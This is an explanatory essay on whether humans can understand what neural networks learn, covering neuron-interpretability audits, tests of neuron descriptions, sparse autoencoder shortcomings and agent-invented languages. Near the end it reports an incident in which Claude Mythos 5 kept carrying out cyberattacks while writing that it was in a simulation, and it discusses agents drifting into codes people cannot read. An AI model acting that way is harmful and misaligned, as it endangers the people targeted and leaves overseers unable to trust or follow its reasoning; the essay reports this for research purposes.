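
### Explanatory Optimism

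Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn in order to generalise, that is, to handle new data by using regularities in their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that trying to explain networks by their mechanisms would be hopeless if it were false.

A strong form of the conjecture would cover every network that generalises, including future ones far more capable than people. A weaker form might cover only the networks people have built so far, or most of what matters in them. The weak form is enough to justify the research. Experiments can support it one network at a time, but no number of successes with today's networks would establish the strong form.

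The link between understanding and compression is one reason for optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from one equation and its starting point. A network that generalises must have learned some structure like this from its data, and data with structure can be described more briefly than by listing every observation. If a network has only memorised random answers, there may be no description shorter than the list, but the conjecture doesn't cover such networks.

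A description can be much shorter than the data it describes and still be too long for a person to read and remember. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 23 years to read a billion words.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take much of their view of explanation from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He considers limits of memory and speed to be practical problems that we can solve with writing and computers. The idea resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs if it has enough time and memory.

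But a person can run a program without understanding it. A clerk could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and learn nothing about what the model represents. This example doesn't refute Deutsch's claim, which is about explanations, but the claim needs more support than the comparison with computers provides. It depends on every regularity having an explanation that a person can take in a few parts at a time.

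Whether aids can help depends on how the parts of an explanation are connected. Suppose 20 yes-or-no factors influence some output. If each factor has a separate effect, a person can learn the 20 effects, write them down and add them up. If the output depends on the exact combination in a way that follows no simpler rule, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and knowing the result for one doesn't help predict the others. A person could record all the results in a notebook but would still have no explanation of them.

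*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses a more general version of this worry, that as systems become more complex, so do accurate explanations of them, until the explanations are useless to us. It replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This helps with experiments, because researchers can repeat a computation exactly and change any number in it. It helps less with complexity because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, people design the training procedure but not what the network learns.

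The physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will soon produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he calls this the "dystopia of future science", but he thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. That would work for the 20 separate factors, and also for an argument with millions of steps if people could group the steps into lemmas, understand each lemma and then use it without thinking about its proof.

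People can know that a mathematical proof is correct before anyone understands it. Pierucci and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents produced the solution, exchanging millions of messages, and it came with a version that a computer could check. People may well understand a proof like this later, and a group can share the work, with each member understanding one part. Similarly, a representation could be too complicated for any one person to understand without being beyond human understanding.

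Time is a harder limit to overcome in practice. If researchers needed thirty years to explain a network that its developers replaced after six months, the strong form of the conjecture could be true without helping anyone decide whether to use the network.

### How many neurons people can describe

These arguments don't establish how much of a real network people can describe. Researchers can estimate this without the bias of labelled searches by choosing parts of a network regardless of what they seem to mean, then counting how many they can describe. The neurons in a language model's MLP blocks are convenient for this. Each layer has an MLP block, which computes thousands of intermediate numbers from the residual stream and adds a weighted combination of them back into the stream. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron.

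In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of these neurons. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

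Earlier results looked much worse. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study from the same year, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The models and standards have changed since then, so these figures aren't directly comparable with later ones. But they show that it would have been risky in 2023 to conclude that a neuron had alien content because nobody had found a description of it.

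Cammarata gives an example of how neurons come to look incoherent. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape that both have. D's triggers might likewise share something simple that nobody has noticed.

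Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the network's design raised the share of interpretable neurons to 99–100%, without more training data or a larger network. So the original neurons were hard to interpret partly because of how the network had learned and partly because the tools people used to study it were weak.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and a single score is only a rough guide. When a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active, the text may be about other voyages or steam engines. Audits count these topics as related, which is reasonable when testing whether the neuron is a random mixture. But if the question is whether "*Titanic*" translates the neuron's content, the related topics could be where the network's category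 differs from ours. "Violated expectation" would also look like a good label for D to someone who examined only the strongest activations.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions more carefully on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into modes by these connections. Most had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than any other. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

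A second AI model, given only a description of a neuron, had to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because almost any description of a topic will rule out most random passages. One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would still do well. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is better evidence that they had found what the neurons respond to.

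In the hardest test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The missing 27% could include content that the description left out. It could also reflect how hard it is to predict a precise number from a sentence. For example, someone who understands the phrase "very bright red" still can't tell from it exactly how bright the red is.

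Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The failed description of the "John" neuron clearly shows how a poor tool can make ordinary content look strange. But Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which can only return tokens, so their method would also tend to give an unfamiliar concept a familiar name.

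Even a network full of readable neurons could be hard to understand as a whole. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of a model increased its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each of those 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, reading the descriptions for one token would take about 190 hours.

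The length of an explanation depends heavily on what it has to explain, and explaining one behaviour doesn't require examining all of a model's representations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

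Other researchers have been cautious about Cammarata's conclusions. Newsroom America reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Hilton's estimate needn't conflict with the 90% figure, because someone who knows what every word in a long contract means may still not know what happens if one party breaks it.

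The neurons may also be unusually easy to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical network packs extra features into the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not into the MLP neurons. A direction in the residual stream such as D could then be hard to describe even if every neuron that contributed to it had a clear function. The neuron studies make untranslatable content look much less common than it did in 2023, but the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands could still contain some. In a network with a million neurons, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and researchers would have to study them individually to learn whether they were noise, ordinary content or something else.

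### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from its features, but never perfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with versions rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

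People had often overlooked this because the increase in loss looks small. Bushnaq explains that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since improvements get harder to achieve as a model gets better. The same warning applies to the 2.9% increase that Tigges and colleagues accepted.

The missing part therefore can't be just harmless noise, since removing noise would hardly affect the model's predictions. Some of the damage may come from errors that the autoencoder adds, but some probably comes from information that the model uses and the features don't capture. The damage doesn't indicate that this information is untranslatable. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, so it may leave out rare but ordinary things, such as the name of a small town. The autoencoder's error, like the activation variance outside the J-space, measures what one method misses.

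Later work gives more reason to blame the method. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP block does to its input. Many transcoder features were essentially copies of single neurons, with directions that lined up with those neurons and activity at the same times. The remaining features varied when the transcoder was trained from different random starting weights, and they didn't match how the block responds to small changes in its input. Yet many represented additional concepts that people could interpret.

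So a feature can be easy to label and still be a poor guide to what the network computes. D was supposed to be the opposite, important to the network but impossible to label. Anyone who finds a feature like D should retrain the tool from several random starting points. If the feature appears only once, it is probably an artefact. Studying neurons in the MLP blocks avoids this problem, because they are part of the network and can be found without training a tool.

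### Text that people can't follow

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and AI agents write messages to one another. People can read these texts without looking inside the model, so they may too readily take a passage that makes no sense as evidence that the model thinks in ways humans can't understand. Most of the evidence so far comes from agents that learned to communicate in order to complete a task.

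Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela with agents that had first learned to communicate in human language. When training then rewarded the agents only for success at a task, their language drifted from normal usage while remaining useful to them. Adding requirements about grammar and meaning could limit the drift. Suppose, for example, that two agents earn a reward whenever a parcel arrives on time. If one of them happens to write "blue" in messages about urgent parcels and the other learns to hurry when it reads the word, "blue" will come to mean "urgent". An outsider would find the messages baffling, but could learn to translate them fully by watching what the second agent does.

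Some invented codes would take more work to interpret. In another study cited by Pierucci and colleagues, Kottur and others found that agents did almost perfectly at their task with messages that people could hardly interpret. The messages also weren't compositional, so the meaning of a whole message didn't follow from the meanings of its parts. With ten colours and ten shapes, an interpreter has to learn 20 words if each colour and shape has its own word, but 100 symbols if every combination has its own unrelated symbol. Learning 100 symbols is tedious, but each one still means something like "red square".

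Training of this kind could eventually change agents' representations as well as their code. Pierucci and colleagues point to evidence that agents come to represent more strongly the properties their messages distinguish, and that communicating agents' representations become more alike. They suggest that groups of agents might therefore settle on distinctions that help them coordinate but have no human equivalent. This is a plausible way for untranslatable representations to arise, and a better reason to expect them than counting sets of states, but nobody has yet shown that it has happened.

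Written reasoning can also mislead people when every sentence is clear. In one of the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation, although it had substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the evidence clearer didn't reliably stop its attacks. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. They don't take the case as evidence of an untranslatable representation, since "This is a simulation" is easy to understand but may not describe the state that guided the model's actions.

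When a passage of a model's reasoning is unreadable, researchers can first delete it and let the model continue. If the answers are just as good, the passage may well have been noise. If they get worse, researchers can replace the passage with a plain-English version of what they think it means. A replacement that restores the model's performance would suggest that the passage was shorthand for something ordinary. If every replacement failed, researchers would still have to check whether the model was using the passage's content or only benefiting from the extra computation it performs while writing more tokens.
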